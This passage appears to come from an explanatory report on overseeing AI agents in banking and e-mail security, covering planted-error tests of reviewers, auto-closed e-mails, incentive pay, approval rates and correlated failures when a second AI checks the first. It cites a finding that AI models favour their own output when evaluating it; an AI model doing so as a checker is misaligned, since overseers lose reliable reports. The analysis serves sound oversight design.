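It takes time to plant enough errors to judge individual reviewers. The bank with 40 reviewers handles 3,600 cases a day. If 1% of these are planted errors, the team sees 36 a day, or 720 in 20 working days. That is enough to estimate the team's miss rate, but each reviewer will have seen only about 18. A reviewer who missed four of them could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 45%. The bank should therefore use the first month's results to judge the process, not individual employees.

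The planted errors must resemble the system's own. If they are easier to spot, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. The bank must also make sure that approving a planted case has no real effect, such as releasing money to a thief.

### Sending people fewer cases

Microsoft's product automatically closes e-mails that it considers harmless, so analysts see only the rest. The measured 6.5-fold gain in attacks found per minute fell to about threefold when Bono assumed a less accurate agent and more attacks. He compared the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with the group that did not know about the agent, and attributed roughly 80% of the gain to showing analysts fewer harmless e-mails and the rest to the verdicts and explanations.

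When the agent closes e-mails automatically, nobody sees the attacks among them. Analysts who were shown a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught 54% of such attacks, although Bono argues that automatic closing loses little because analysts tend to agree with these verdicts anyway. With the less accurate agent, the combination of agent and analysts found 70% of attacks, against 79% for analysts alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but in a trial of this size that does not prove the two are equally safe. Analysts who check a random sample of the closed e-mails should do so without seeing the verdicts.

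### Rewarding good decisions

The Financial Stability Board suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. This is sensible, because a reviewer whose manager counts only completed cases has a reason to approve quickly. But the effect of this suggestion has not been measured.

The two experiments suggest that paying reviewers for good decisions may not help much. Bono paid analysts partly by accuracy and speed, with four points for identifying a malicious e-mail and one for a harmless one, yet nearly half of those who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still missed the attack. The professionals in the lending and hiring experiment also earned more for better choices, yet ignored advice that would have earned them more. Neither experiment included an unpaid group, so payment may have helped somewhat. A firm that tries it should reward correct approvals as well as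 correct overrides, because paying only for overrides will lead reviewers to make more of them, including wrong ones.

### Tracking how often reviewers approve

The Board's advice to look for reviewers who approve everything, or who override an agent constantly, also has no measured effect behind it. It can tell a manager where to look, but the approval rate depends on three separate things. If *a* is the share of proposals that are right, *w* the share of right proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and *m* the share of wrong proposals that she misses, then

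approval rate = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*m*

One observed number can't reveal three unknown ones. Here are three invented teams that each approve 980 of 1,000 proposals.

| | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals caught | Right proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Good system, reviewers who reject at random | 20 | 0 or 1 | 19 or 20 |
| Poor system, reviewers who miss most errors | 100 | 20 | 0 |

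The first team's system might be ready for more autonomy, while the third team lets through 80 errors. A manager who sees only the 98% can't tell the teams apart. She could estimate *m* from planted errors and *a* by having other people redo a random sample without seeing the system's output. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes an AI assistant whose reasoning had influenced the team's own analysts, and similarly suggests hiring outside analysts to repeat some of the work.

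### Adding a second AI system as a checker

A second AI system doesn't get tired and can read everything the first one produces. But like the fraud reviewer in the earlier example, it may struggle with the same cases as the first system. Ghanem expresses the effect with a formula from earlier research on software failures. For a case *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the first system makes an error and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is

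average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss errors on the same kinds of cases where the first system makes them most often. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 payments are unusual. The first system is wrong on 1% of the ordinary payments and 11% of the unusual ones, or 200 in total. The checker misses 5% of errors on ordinary payments and 55% on unusual ones, so about 65 errors get through. A manager who knew only the averages over all payments, a 2% error rate for the first system and a 10% miss rate for the checker, might expect 20. The checker is still worth having, since it catches the other 135 errors.

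A checker bought from another company may still miss the same errors, because both companies may have trained their models on much the same public data. Ghanem also cites a finding that AI models tend to favour their own output when they evaluate it. His broader claim, that systems which build, defend and test software fail together, remains a hypothesis. A bank therefore has to measure the benefit of adding a second AI to its review process on its own cases.

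A checker that works very differently from the system it checks is less likely to make the same mistakes. Ghanem recommends fixed rules and mathematical proofs for the kinds of error they can cover. A fixed limit can reliably stop a basket of shares that is thousands of times too large, but it can't determine whether an unusual loan is sensible.
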